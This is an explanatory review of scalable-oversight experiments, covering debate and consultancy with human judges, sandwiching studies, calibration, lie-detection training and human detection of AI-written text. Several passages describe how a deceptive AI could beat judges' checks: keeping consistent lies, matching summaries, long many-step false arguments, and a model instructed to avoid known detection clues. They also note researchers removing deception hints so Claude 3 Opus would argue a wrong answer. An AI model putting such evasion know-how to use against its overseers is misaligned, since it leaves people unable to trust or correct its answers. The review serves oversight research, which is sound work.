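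The improvement probably didn't come from people simply guessing again, even though the group started below 50% and random guesses would tend to raise its score. Of the 54 people who began with the wrong answer, 19 switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who began with the right answer abandoned it. With random guessing, the numbers switching in each direction would have been much closer. But the final score of 57.6% is not impressive in itself, since 92 people tossing coins would do at least that well about one time in eleven.

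The study gives fairly good evidence that a debate can correct beginners' mistakes, but much less evidence that it beats consultancy, in which there is a single adviser. Accuracy in the consultancy group of 80 fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100. The two groups ended nine points apart in accuracy, and a gap that wide would arise by chance about one time in four if the methods were equally good. The groups also had different starting points and different tasks, since people in the consultancy group could question the model and those in the debate group could only read. Average pay was £16.93 an hour for debate and £11.48 for consultancy.

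Carro and colleagues also found a way to get more accurate judgments from beginners without training them. They put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took each group's majority vote. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Discussion was less useful, since in a separate condition, people who talked the question over after reading the debate were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it. If the future overseer is a panel of ordinary people who vote independently, a single beginner may be a poor guide to how the panel will perform.

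### Judges who could not program

A project at New York University tried to create a gap in understanding that judges couldn't close by reading quotations from a hidden text. It recruited five people who couldn't program to judge questions about code. Each question showed a function, an input and two possible outputs, and the judge had to decide which output the function would produce. Language models argued about the answer in debates and consultancies. The judges could also use a search engine, though on average they visited fewer than one website per session.

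The researchers ran two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies. The first used GPT-4 Turbo on fairly easy problems, and the second used Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus on much harder ones. They then dropped the project in that form, chiefly because the models were bad at arguing for wrong answers. The models couldn't do this competently on easy questions, and on hard ones the honest side made too many mistakes as well.

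The team had tried to help the dishonest side. Claude 3 Opus refused to take part if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone, so the team removed the hints. They also gave the dishonest model a doctored record of the program's steps, so it could point to specific values while defending the wrong output. It still made obvious errors. Giving the two sides different instructions didn't work either, because the models then wrote in noticeably different styles, and a judge could have learned to tell them apart without following the argument.

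The team used the consultancies to check whether the experiment was valid. If an AI can exploit a judge's ignorance, a dishonest consultant should often succeed. The judges were right too often for that, so the team concluded that the setting lacked the danger that debate is supposed to guard against, and did not treat the outcome as evidence against debate.

All five judges had previously worked on Khan and colleagues' debate experiments, so they were practiced at judging, but they didn't know the subject. This gave the project a wide knowledge gap without naive judges. The test still wasn't informative, because the AI was too weak to exploit the judges' ignorance, and using people who had never judged a debate would not have fixed that. Current models make far fewer mistakes in code, which removes one obstacle, but developers still train them not to mislead people.

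### Can these results be compared with those from practiced judges?

People who judged one debate scored 57.6%, well below the 84% and 88% scored by practiced judges, but the studies differ in many ways besides how much practice the judges had.

| Study | Judges' practice | Form of the debate | Experts and their advantage | Effect of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Often 30 tasks or more, with feedback | One argument per side, no questions | Writers who had read the whole story | No gain over quotations alone |
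| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Best half of a pilot group, with feedback | Arguments and counter-arguments, no questions | Writers who had read the whole story | No gain over quotations alone |
| Rahman and colleagues | About 15 sessions | Three rounds, with questions | GPT-4o with reference sources | 10 points above consultancy |
| Carro and colleagues | One session | Three rounds, no questions | Claude Opus 4.5 with wider knowledge | 16 points above judges' first answers |
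| Michael and colleagues | About 22 sessions, with feedback | Judge chose the length and could ask questions | People with a hidden story | 10 points above consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | About 160 sessions before the test | Three rounds, with and without questions | Language models with a hidden story | 10 points above consultancy |

The last column combines different measures, because some studies compare debate with consultancy, some with the judge's own first answer, and some with quotations that have no argument attached.

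The judges' prior beliefs may matter most. The judges in New York usually began with no opinion, so a debate only had to inform them. In the study by Carro and colleagues, 59% of the people in the debate condition began with the wrong answer, so the debate had to change their minds. This difference could explain much of the gap between 57.6% and 84% even if practice had no effect.

The type of gap between judge and experts also differs. A judge who can't see the story depends on the experts for almost everything, so a good debate can help a lot. That judge can also rely on verified quotations. Carro and colleagues' judges had none, and had to decide which of two confident models to believe about fusion reactors.

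The number of turns is probably a smaller problem than it looks. In one experiment in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, the AI judge was equally accurate with one-turn and two-turn debates. A human judge might still benefit from a longer exchange, especially with the chance to ask questions, which the judges in New York and those on the COVID-19 claims had.

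The debaters range in strength from freelance writers to Claude Opus 4.5, and the New York results suggest that debater strength alone can shift accuracy by several points. Pay also varies. The Mechanical Turk workers earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for each right answer, which rewards speed as well as accuracy, unlike the hourly wage in New York.

Comparing these studies does not isolate the effect of practice, because they also differ in other ways. If those differences are ignored, practice could just as easily seem harmful, since people who judged a single debate gained 16 points from it, while Parrish and colleagues' selected judges, who got feedback after every question, gained nothing.

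Comparisons within a single study are more informative, and the one-turn study allows one. Parrish and colleagues found that the accuracy of people who had done at least 50 tasks in the same version had risen by about four points, mostly after the first 20 tasks. The rise was similar in all three versions, including the one with no arguments to judge, so these people had apparently become better at finding things in a story within 90 seconds but no better at using a debate. If longer debates showed the same pattern, results from beginners would understate how accurate trained judges can be but would still allow a fair comparison between methods.

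## Which skills gained in practice would still work against a superhuman system?

Practice makes judges better stand-ins for future overseers only if what they learn would still work on a much stronger opponent. One test is whether a skill still helps when the opponent knows about it and plans around it. A judge who watches for repeated quotations loses that clue once the opponent stops repeating itself. Asking for a passage and looking it up still helps, because the opponent has to produce the passage or visibly refuse.

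The table applies this test to six things judges can learn. The last column is an interpretation, because the evidence comes from judges who faced other people or fairly weak models.

| What the judge learns | What a much stronger system would change | Would the skill survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Catching clumsy lies | It would tell fewer of them | Probably not |
| Knowing the debaters' habits | Its habits would differ, and it could learn the judge's | Probably not |
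| Guessing what the question writer had in mind | Little, but real questions have no answer key to guess at | Almost certainly not |
| Knowing the subject | It would make fewer mistakes that the judge could spot unaided | Less and less as a source of answers; unclear as a help in following arguments |
| Following the structure of an argument | It could argue at a length or depth that nobody can follow, but a second system could point out the gaps | Probably in debate, up to some level of complexity |
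| Calibration and patience | It could make a wrong answer feel certain | In part |

### Catching lies and knowing the debaters

GPT-4 lied clumsily, which helps explain why judges in New York were more accurate when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues add that an honest consultant may never give an equally clear signal of its honesty, so the judge can still have some doubt about it.

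Suppose a future consultant fooled judges 40% of the time when it lied, as the human consultants did, and judges trusted its honest arguments no more than they trusted GPT-4's. Judges would then be right about 67% of the time overall, instead of 80%.

The group discussed its tricks in feedback sessions, and Michael and colleagues list them. Judges could ask GPT-4 to summarize the whole story, which sometimes led it to reveal the right answer when it was defending the wrong one. Asking it about the other answer often had the same effect. Judges also learned to distrust arguments with few quotations, or with quotations that had little to do with the claim. These tricks worked on a model that had been trained to be helpful and honest and was bad at keeping up a lie. A system trying to deceive its overseer would write a summary that matched its answer.

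Other techniques on the list depend less on the opponent's mistakes. Judges asked consultants to extend a quotation, to quote specific line numbers, or to quote parts of the story they had not mentioned, sometimes chosen at random. A consultant can't prepare for a random request, and the software guaranteed that the quotations were genuine. But a consultant could quote at most 500 characters per turn from a story of about 28,000 characters, and random requests would rarely find anything useful in a much larger body of evidence. Dishonest human consultants had also begun to adapt by saying that the story contained no evidence for the other answer and by acting cooperative when the judge grew suspicious.

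Some judges seem to have been much better than others at handling GPT-4. Under the statistical model in the paper's appendix, a judge one standard deviation above average would be right about 97% of the time with an AI consultant, and a judge one standard deviation below average about 52%. For human debates, the range is only 79% to 90%. We would expect such a wide spread with the AI consultant if some judges knew the tricks and others didn't, but 76 sessions are too few to measure it precisely.

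Judges also relied on a more general idea of how skilled the debaters were. The original debate proposal had judges vote against anyone caught lying. Michael and colleagues dropped that rule because their debaters made honest mistakes, and told judges to work out which answer the question writer had marked as correct. A judge following that instruction has to decide why a debater left a claim unanswered. A student may have run out of space or missed the claim, but a nearly perfect debater probably had no good answer. A judge who has spent months with students has learned to make allowances for such lapses, and would have to unlearn that habit when the debaters improved.

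Learning an AI's habits is hard even when the AI stays the same. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) measured what people believed about their own abilities and those of other people and AI agents. People overestimated the agents relative to themselves. They also expected an agent that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence against this, and they never fully learned where each agent was strong or weak.

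What people learn about one model can hurt their performance when the developer replaces it. In an experiment in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), workers labeled objects as defective or not with advice from an AI. When the researchers swapped in a more accurate version that made mistakes in new places, the workers did worse than they would have with the old one. Their performance stabilized once they had learned where the new version failed. Overseers of a superhuman system might be unable to relearn this way, because someone would have to tell them when they were wrong.

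### Guessing what the question writer had in mind

Judges in the New York experiment had to predict which of two answers a question writer had marked as correct, which is not strictly the same as deciding what was true in the story. Michael and colleagues explained to everyone how the questions had been written, and they consider this knowledge essential for judging in their experiments. Even a wrong option usually has some basis in the story. Judges who know this can wonder, when a consultant insists that there is no evidence at all for the other answer, why anyone would have offered it as a choice.

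In the successful debate about *The Cool War*, the judge used such clues alongside better ones. In explaining the final verdict, the judge guessed that the Russian spy's use of the Cubans as scapegoats was the story's closing twist. Expecting a twist helps in guessing the plot of a science-fiction story, but not in deciding whether a drug is safe. The judge also noticed that the honest side's quotations came from later in the story than the other side's, and that the other side had not disputed them. Noticing that evidence has gone undisputed could help with almost any question.

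The table's most confident entry is for this skill, because its loss doesn't depend on how strong AI becomes. When someone asks a real question, there is no hidden answer key. Michael and colleagues point out that if such a question is ambiguous, its meaning depends on the asker's situation and goals. Debaters would then have to find out about these. They could also try to persuade the judge to read the question in a way that suits them, which practice on test questions does not prepare a judge for.

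### What people learned from working with a chatbot

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported the first sandwiching experiment, and it recorded what people learned from practice in more detail than most experiments. People answered difficult four-option questions with help from an unreliable chatbot that Anthropic had built. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection drawn mostly from practice exams for students and professionals. The others came from QuALITY and were about stories of about 5,000 words. People had five minutes for each story and could search its text while they talked to the chatbot, which had the full story.

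Surge AI, a data-labeling company, supplied five people for each set of questions. Each person answered 100 questions with the chatbot and a different 100 without it, and saw the correct answer after each one. The researchers left out the results of one person in each group, who scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY without help, because the design requires people who lack something the model can provide.

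| Percentage of answers that were right | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, with the best prompting tested | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, votes pooled | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the model beat both the model's best score and their own unaided score on each set. This is a success for untrained people with an untrustworthy assistant, but Bowman and colleagues did not think it showed that conversation would be enough to oversee more capable systems. This was partly because feedback had removed one of the main difficulties an overseer would otherwise face, which is working out when a method is reliable enough to trust.

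Feedback made little measurable difference to accuracy. People improved by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of their work with the model, and three of the eight did not improve at all. They may have learned most of what they could within the first few questions. Their notes still contain lessons, some of which would carry over to a stronger system better than others.

Participants learned to trust the chatbot on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. That was good advice about one model from 2022, but someone who applied it to a current model would distrust the wrong things. Participants also learned to check whether the chatbot would contradict itself, by restarting the conversation and asking again or by turning each option into a separate true-or-false question. This works on any system whose mistakes are inconsistent, but not on one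 that is consistently wrong or lies carefully.

On QuALITY, the most reliable method one participant found was to ask for a quotation and look it up in the story. A superhuman system could not easily get around this check, although it could choose which passages to show. The method also needs a source the judge can consult and understand, and some of the hardest questions will not have one.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

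Bowman and colleagues suggested that careful questioning had helped people on the exam questions. Gabriel Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the conversations in *Confirmation bias* and found that people who questioned the chatbot more were less likely to be right. On average, they sent it 4.5 messages on MMLU questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and accuracy was highest when they asked nothing. In a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

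Recchia and colleagues propose that people may have answered the question themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the model told them. This would make the pair more accurate than either alone, even if the person could not tell a good answer from a bad one.

The size of the advantage follows from counting the cases. When the judge knows the answer, the pair is right. When the judge doesn't, the pair is right only if the model is. Compared with the model alone, the pair therefore gains only on questions where the judge knows the answer and the model is wrong:

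gain over the model = probability that the judge knows and the model is wrong

If the judge's knowledge is independent of the model's mistakes, the judge raises accuracy by k × (1 − m), where k is the share of questions the judge knows and m is the model's accuracy. A judge who knows 30% of the answers adds 10.5 percentage points to a model that is right 65% of the time, for a combined score of 75.5%. The same judge adds only 1.5 points to a model that is right 95% of the time, because there are fewer mistakes to correct. In practice the gain would probably shrink faster than this, because a very capable model's remaining mistakes are likely to be on questions that people can't answer either.

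The MMLU figures fit this explanation well. People working alone were right 57.2% of the time. If they guessed at random when they didn't know the answer, they knew about 43% of the answers. If they had accepted the model's direct answers on the rest, they would have scored 75.6%, and people with the model scored 75.4%. The close match is partly luck. People and the model often know the answers to the same questions, so deferring would help less than this calculation implies. Good questioning may have made up the difference, but the accuracy figures can be explained without it.

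The link between long conversations and wrong answers is weaker evidence than it appears. People ask more about hard questions and are more likely to get them wrong, so the link would exist even if questioning helped. Recchia and colleagues claim only that deference may account for some of the gain. They found no such link on QuALITY, where people could hardly know the answers in advance. There the gain more likely came from finding passages and checking them.

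The calculation means that an experiment comparing practiced and naive judges can reward the wrong kind of practice. If feedback teaches judges when to rely on their own knowledge and when to defer, their scores will rise even if they get no better at evaluating arguments. Subject experts would gain even more because they know more of the answers, but their advantage would also fade as the models caught up. Subject knowledge might also let a judge follow an argument that a layperson could not, and experiments often fail to separate this benefit from that of knowing the answers. The extended version of *Confirmation bias* discusses a study in which more capable models were better judges of debates, and notes that they may simply have known more of the answers.

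### Checking an AI that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues ran two studies on subjects that most participants did not know: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. In both, the AI gave its own answer to a two-option question and was right 75% of the time. Having the AI give its own answer is closer to ordinary use than a consultancy in which it is assigned one.

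The first study tested whether people could use Bowman and colleagues' lessons without having learned them through practice. On Prolific, 192 people received written advice based on the techniques Bowman's participants had found useful, including restarting the conversation to look for contradictions. Each person then discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, spending about seven minutes on each. Their accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, below the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer the model gave when asked directly.

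The people reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases in which the model's direct answer was wrong, but a wrong answer in roughly 100 of the 576 cases in which it was right. They were therefore less accurate overall than the model's direct answers. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both answers, and this group did better on the questions where the model's direct answer was wrong. Its overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others.

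Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which someone improved on GPT-3.5's wrong answer. In 20 of them, the model switched to supporting the right answer and didn't clearly contradict itself later, so the person needed little skill. In 40, people found contradictions, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that deceived competently or held consistent false beliefs. The most successful questioner's approach may not offer future overseers much either. When GPT-3.5 imitated that person's conversations, its accuracy rose from 75% to 84.9%, apparently because the long exchanges gave it more chances to correct its answer.

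Reading advice for a few minutes is arguably not practice. The second study gave people much more time. It recruited 106 freelancers who had already completed a small version of the task, and each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

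The group with the list was right 73% of the time and the group without it 74%, both close to the 75% they would have got by always agreeing with GPT-4. After their research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Some said they had found nothing that contradicted the answer and took this as support for it. Later participants, who could earn an extra $15 for every right answer, showed the same pattern.

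Another ten people answered the questions by searching the web without AI help. They were also right 73% of the time on average, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. With only ten people in the group, this could be chance, but it could also mean that seeing the AI's answer keeps the best researchers from using their skill. Professional experience in medicine or law made no clear difference among the 106, though few of them had any.

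These studies are strong evidence against assuming that time, money and a list of good questions will make people effective overseers. They are weaker evidence about debate, because neither study had a second system answer the first over several rounds. Recchia and colleagues stress that their results apply only to the simple methods they tested. Their experts also judged that only 39% of GPT-4's suggested points of investigation were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer, so better suggestions might have helped.

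### Skills that could matter more as AI improves

Supporters of practiced judges can accept nearly everything above and still argue that some skills will gain value. Calibration is a good candidate because, as the deference calculation shows, a judge's mistaken certainty does more harm when the model is more accurate. Suppose a judge knows 30% of the answers but also overrules the model on some other questions out of mistaken certainty. If the model is right 65% of the time, the judge can do this on about 16% of all questions before losing the advantage over the model. If the model is right 95% of the time, the limit is about 1.6%.

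People don't become well calibrated just by working with an AI, even with feedback. In Bowman and colleagues' study, people answering MMLU questions alone were slightly underconfident, averaging 54% confidence and 57% accuracy. With the chatbot's help they became overconfident, averaging 80% confidence and 75% accuracy. When the pooled vote had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right on only 81% of MMLU questions and 88% of QuALITY questions.

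Even beginner judges' confidence gives some indication of whether their verdicts are right. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people who had read a debate were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 74.0% of the time when they reported a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Raising that threshold to 85 left fewer than three in ten of the verdicts and increased accuracy only to 75.0%. A developer could use such ratings to decide which verdicts need a second look, but could not treat them as the probability that a verdict is right. Training could presumably narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy, as it seems to have done for Khan and colleagues' judges.

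It is less clear how well calibration would carry over, because it depends partly on the opponent. Practice teaches a judge how sure to be when an argument feels convincing. If arguments that feel 90% convincing have come from the honest side nine times out of ten, the judge is right to say 90%. A better liar could make a false answer feel just as convincing, and 90% would then be too high even though the judge had done nothing differently. An AI judge trained on weak debaters would face the same problem. A practiced judge would probably still understand that a stated probability has consequences, and still be willing to answer 50% when the arguments have settled nothing.

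Patience helps a judge mainly when someone uses the extra time on the judge's behalf. Another round of debate lets the honest side reply, while another round of consultancy gives the same adviser another chance to persuade. The judge who spent eleven rounds of consultancy on *The Cool War* still favored the wrong answer. The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers for 20 minutes had no one arguing the other side to point out what they had missed.

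The strongest candidate is the habit of insisting that each side answer the other's claims. The judge has to notice when a claim goes unanswered, but can leave finding the flaw in it, which the judge can't do, to the opposing system, which gets better at this as AI improves. Michael and colleagues expect penalties for exposed lies to become more useful with stronger debaters for a similar reason. They also hope that judges will eventually be able to treat a missing rebuttal as proof, because a strong enough debater would have found one if it existed. The study of oversight in four games offers some support. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate had the highest success rate of the methods at any given gap in ability, although it too did worse against stronger systems.

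Practice with weak debaters may do little to teach judges to notice when an argument goes unanswered. Judges in New York rated how well debaters responded to each other on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4 averaged 1.6 and human debaters only 2.5. A judge who mostly hears debaters talk past each other learns to decide without replies, which is poor preparation for debates where a missing reply is informative. It is also an open question in research on expertise whether such habits transfer easily to a new setting.

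One kind of argument could also defeat a judge who does everything right. Michael and colleagues describe earlier debates between people on counterintuitive physics questions, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano organized. A dishonest debater could build a long argument out of many small steps. Both debaters knew the argument was wrong, but neither could confidently say which step was mistaken. The honest debater then has no specific rebuttal, and a judge who treats a missing rebuttal as proof will choose the wrong answer.

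Michael and colleagues saw no serious problem of this kind in their own debates, where the questions were about short stories and the debaters could quote the text. On harder questions, the judge's safest response would be to report low confidence and decide only when one side has positively proved its case. A practiced judge may be better at recognizing when to do this. This caution would protect the overseer from confidently approving a false answer, but it would leave unsettled some of the questions for which people most need a superhuman system's help.

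## What do other fields show about novices, professionals and the transfer of training?

Psychologists have argued for decades about when experience makes people better judges and when it only makes them more confident. Their research bears on whether judgment trained on one task carries over to another. Other researchers, mostly in economics, law and software engineering, have separately studied when beginners can replace professionals in an experiment.

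### When does experience produce skill?

Daniel Kahneman studied errors in intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein studied experts, such as fire commanders, whose quick decisions are usually good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they found that they largely agreed about when to trust an expert's intuition. The situation must contain cues with a stable relationship to what happens next, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

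Nurses in neonatal intensive care seem to meet both conditions. Some of them could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases, identified the cues and built a course for new nurses. Long-term political forecasting doesn't meet the first condition, and the experienced specialists in Philip Tetlock's research did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. People can still learn when outcomes are uncertain. Poker players learn to recognize good bets, even though they don't know which card comes next, because those bets pay off often enough.

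Overseers of a superhuman system might not have stable cues to learn from. Kahneman and Klein doubt that traders can learn to pick stocks from public information, because the price would already reflect any useful information. A system trained to win over its judges could similarly drop any habit that gave it away, though it could not so easily remove its opponent's rebuttals in a debate.

Feedback is the harder condition to meet. Overseers can get quick feedback on questions with known answers, but on the questions where people most need a superhuman system, it would come late or never. Someone who approves an AI's drug design may find out years later that the drug failed, and still not know whether the AI's argument was at fault.

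Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who believed he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, which infected them and made his predictions come true. Scoring judges by how often they agree with one another could mislead developers in a similar way. Khan and colleagues used agreement to decide which judges to keep, and it worked well on questions where most judges were right. But if an AI convinced most judges of a false answer, the same score would favor the judges who had been fooled.

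Many professionals also have what Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise: they are skilled at some parts of their work and not at others. Auditors, for example, may be good at assessing accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. People find it hard to tell where their own skill ends, and good feedback on short-term tasks can make them overconfident about long-term ones. An overseer who trained on questions with known answers and then moved to questions without them would face the same risk. Klein is more hopeful that professionals can notice when a case doesn't fit any familiar pattern. An overseer who could do this might know when to withhold a verdict.

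Kahneman and Klein also give a reason for optimism about oversight, though they don't discuss AI. Few people can think of a word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket", but nearly everyone accepts "sky" once they hear it. Garry Kasparov saw chess patterns that other grandmasters missed, but they could recognize that he was right when he led them through his thinking. Debate relies on answers being easier to check than to find. However, these listeners were grandmasters themselves, and a beginner would presumably have followed much less. This suggests that subject knowledge may remain useful to an overseer even after the AI knows far more.

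These conditions apply to fast, intuitive judgments. A judge who reads a debate, asks questions and reasons about the replies may depend less on feedback. But the judge probably relies at least partly on intuition to decide when an argument is convincing enough to stop, and feedback matters for that intuition.

### How far does a skill travel?

Psychologists distinguish near transfer, the use of a skill on a similar task, from far transfer, its use on a very different one. By 2002, a century of research had not settled whether far transfer occurs. Barnett and Ceci (2002) argued in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* that researchers had been comparing unlike things, and they classified studies along nine dimensions. Three describe what is transferred: the kind of skill, the kind of improvement and the demands on memory. The other six describe the context. The table applies those six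 to the judges in the New York debate experiment, and the distances in the last column are an interpretation.

| Context | Practice in New York | Overseeing a superhuman system | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Science-fiction stories | Potentially any subject | Far |
| Physical setting | An online platform | Probably similar | Near |
| Time | Sessions over several months | Possibly years after training | Unclear |
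| Purpose | A research study with a leaderboard | Decisions with real consequences | Fairly far |
| Social setting | Colleagues who took turns debating | AI systems, perhaps with other overseers | Far |
| Form | Written arguments and quotations | Probably text, with code or data | Fairly near |

Barnett and Ceci think it is misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer. They found substantial evidence that transfer occurs under some conditions, but the conditions that matter for many important questions had not been tested. So practice could help an overseer with a new subject but not with a new kind of opponent, or the reverse.

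The strength of an opponent is not one of the nine dimensions. Most of the reviewed research concerned schooling, reasoning and problem solving, where nobody changes the problem to defeat the learner. Lie detection is a closer parallel to AI oversight, because the other person is trying to mislead.

### Training people to catch lies

Untrained people are poor at detecting lies. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 judges, who were right 54% of the time. They correctly identified 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, partly because people tend to believe what they hear.

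Experience on the job makes little difference to how well people detect lies. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) cites an earlier analysis in which professionals such as police officers and psychologists were right 55.5% of the time and lay people 54.2%. These professionals may have spent years questioning liars, but they often had no way to learn which statements were lies.

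Training makes people somewhat better at detecting lies. Hauch and colleagues combined 30 studies that compared trained people with an untrained group, and found an average benefit of 0.33 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical trained person would do better than about 63% of untrained people. Effects varied widely, from −0.67 to 1.42, and the average was higher in published studies (0.37) than in unpublished ones (0.20).

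The benefit depended on what people learned:

| Type of training | Studies | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on whether each verdict was right | 4 | 0.19 |
| Cues in behavior or voice | 10 | 0.28 |
| A combination of methods | 9 | 0.34 |
| Cues in what the speaker says | 7 | 0.65 |

The differences between these types match Kahneman and Klein's account. Liars give away little in their movements or voice, so people can learn little from practice and feedback on those cues. The content of a statement is more informative, because true accounts tend to include more detail and truthful people more often correct themselves or admit that they have forgotten something. In *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues randomly assigned 90 people to a program that teaches people to read very brief facial expressions, a sham program or no training. Those who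 learned to read the expressions were no better at telling truth from lies.

This pattern is discouraging for AI oversight. The most effective training relies on a feature of human memory, the difference between remembering an event and inventing one. An AI has no such memory to draw on even when it tells the truth, and it can produce any amount of detail. Overseers might learn useful cues in the content of AI arguments, but someone would have to discover them first.

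Some apparent gains may also come from a change in how suspicious people are. In the studies that reported truths and lies separately, programs that taught people to look for lies improved accuracy on lies by 0.55 standard deviations and barely changed accuracy on truths. Programs that taught people to look for the truth improved accuracy on truths by 0.78 standard deviations and on lies by 0.25. All of the truth-focused programs used verbal content, so the effect of the training's aim is hard to separate from the effect of its method.

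Training that makes judges more suspicious can raise their accuracy in an experiment but lower it in practice. Suppose trained judges reject 10 percentage points more of the false answers but also 5 points more of the true ones. If half of the answers are false, as in most consultancy studies, accuracy rises by 2.5 points. If the system is right 95% of the time, accuracy falls by about 4 points. Researchers who test practiced judges should therefore report accuracy on true and false answers separately.

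Hauch and colleagues' results provide little evidence about the effects of months of practice. Among the studies that reported how long training took, half lasted no more than 30 minutes and none lasted more than three hours. Programs of 20 minutes or less had no measurable benefit, while longer ones had effects of 0.39 to 0.49. This at least suggests that a few minutes of instructions are a poor substitute for training.

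### Recognizing text written by AI

Experience has a much larger effect on a newer task. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to decide whether articles came from a person or a language model. In the first batch, 30 articles came from American publications and GPT-4o wrote another 30 with the same titles. The five freelancers who often used language models for writing or editing caught 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human ones. The other four, who never used the models or used them only for other things, caught 56.7% and wrongly flagged about half of the human articles. These four were still quite confident, averaging 4 out of 5.

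The experienced group received no training or feedback during the study. They had probably received both through their ordinary work, since a person who asks a model for a draft knows who wrote it. This would satisfy both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. But the group had only nine people, and professional writers and editors may notice style more readily than others. Russell and colleagues first found one frequent user who was nearly perfect, then recruited four more with similar backgrounds, who also did well. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the results could still be due to talent rather than practice.

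A randomized trial provides better evidence that people can learn the skill. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of short passages, one written by a person and one by GPT-4o. Those who were told the right answer after each pair chose correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who weren't. The estimated odds of a correct answer more than doubled over the session for the group given feedback. The other group didn't improve, and were right less than half the time when they were most confident.

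Frequency of AI use made no significant difference in this trial. This seems to contradict Russell and colleagues, but their experts used models specifically for writing and read whole articles, whereas Milička and colleagues asked about AI use in general and showed passages of about 100 words. Milička and colleagues also describe research on experienced teachers, who knew student writing rather than model writing. These teachers recognized good AI-written essays slightly more often than new teachers did, but missed the ones that imitated weak students.

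#### Does the skill carry over to a new model?

Russell and colleagues tested their five experts on articles from two other models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-Pro, an OpenAI reasoning model released during the study. In the final test, the researchers collected the clues the experts relied on and instructed o1-Pro to avoid them. The table gives the percentage of AI articles that each expert caught.

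| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-Pro | o1-Pro avoiding the clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 96.7 | 100 | 96.7 | 90.0 |
| Expert 2 | 96.7 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 86.7 |
| Expert 3 | 86.7 | 100 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Expert 4 | 90.0 | 96.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Expert 5 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Majority vote | 100 | 100 | 96.7 | 100 |

Expert 3 did far worse on o1-Pro after relying heavily on the assumption that informal language is a sign of a human writer. o1-Pro used contractions and slang, so Expert 3 took its articles for human work. Expert 2 relied on words that AI models overuse, but didn't know which words Claude favored. Expert 2 missed a fifth of Claude's articles and wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the same batch. Both experts had done well on GPT-4o, so their scores on one model didn't predict how they would do on the next.

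The other three experts did almost as well as before, even against a model instructed to avoid the clues they used. This is encouraging for practiced judges, because it comes close to testing whether a skill still helps when the opponent knows about it. Having several experts also protected the group, since they looked for different things, so a single practiced judge is a riskier stand-in for a future overseer than a group.

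Later studies had mixed results. Wang, Xing and colleagues, in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, reported an average accuracy of 87.6% for 19 people across nine languages. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 people, who could not tell AI writing from human writing. Most of them judged only a few texts. People who said they were familiar with fake news were more accurate, but accuracy fell after about 30 texts, probably because people got tired. Fatigue can offset the benefit of practice, so a long session is not necessarily a good way to produce a practiced judge.

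Text from current models still contains reliable signs of its origin. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human ones. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly named the developer of 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But people may no longer be able to learn these signs. *StoryScope* (2026) notes that newer versions often remove superficial signs, while deeper habits of storytelling, such as tidy chains of cause and effect, are harder to change. Russell and colleagues' experts mentioned vocabulary in more than half of their explanations, so part of their skill may already be out of date.

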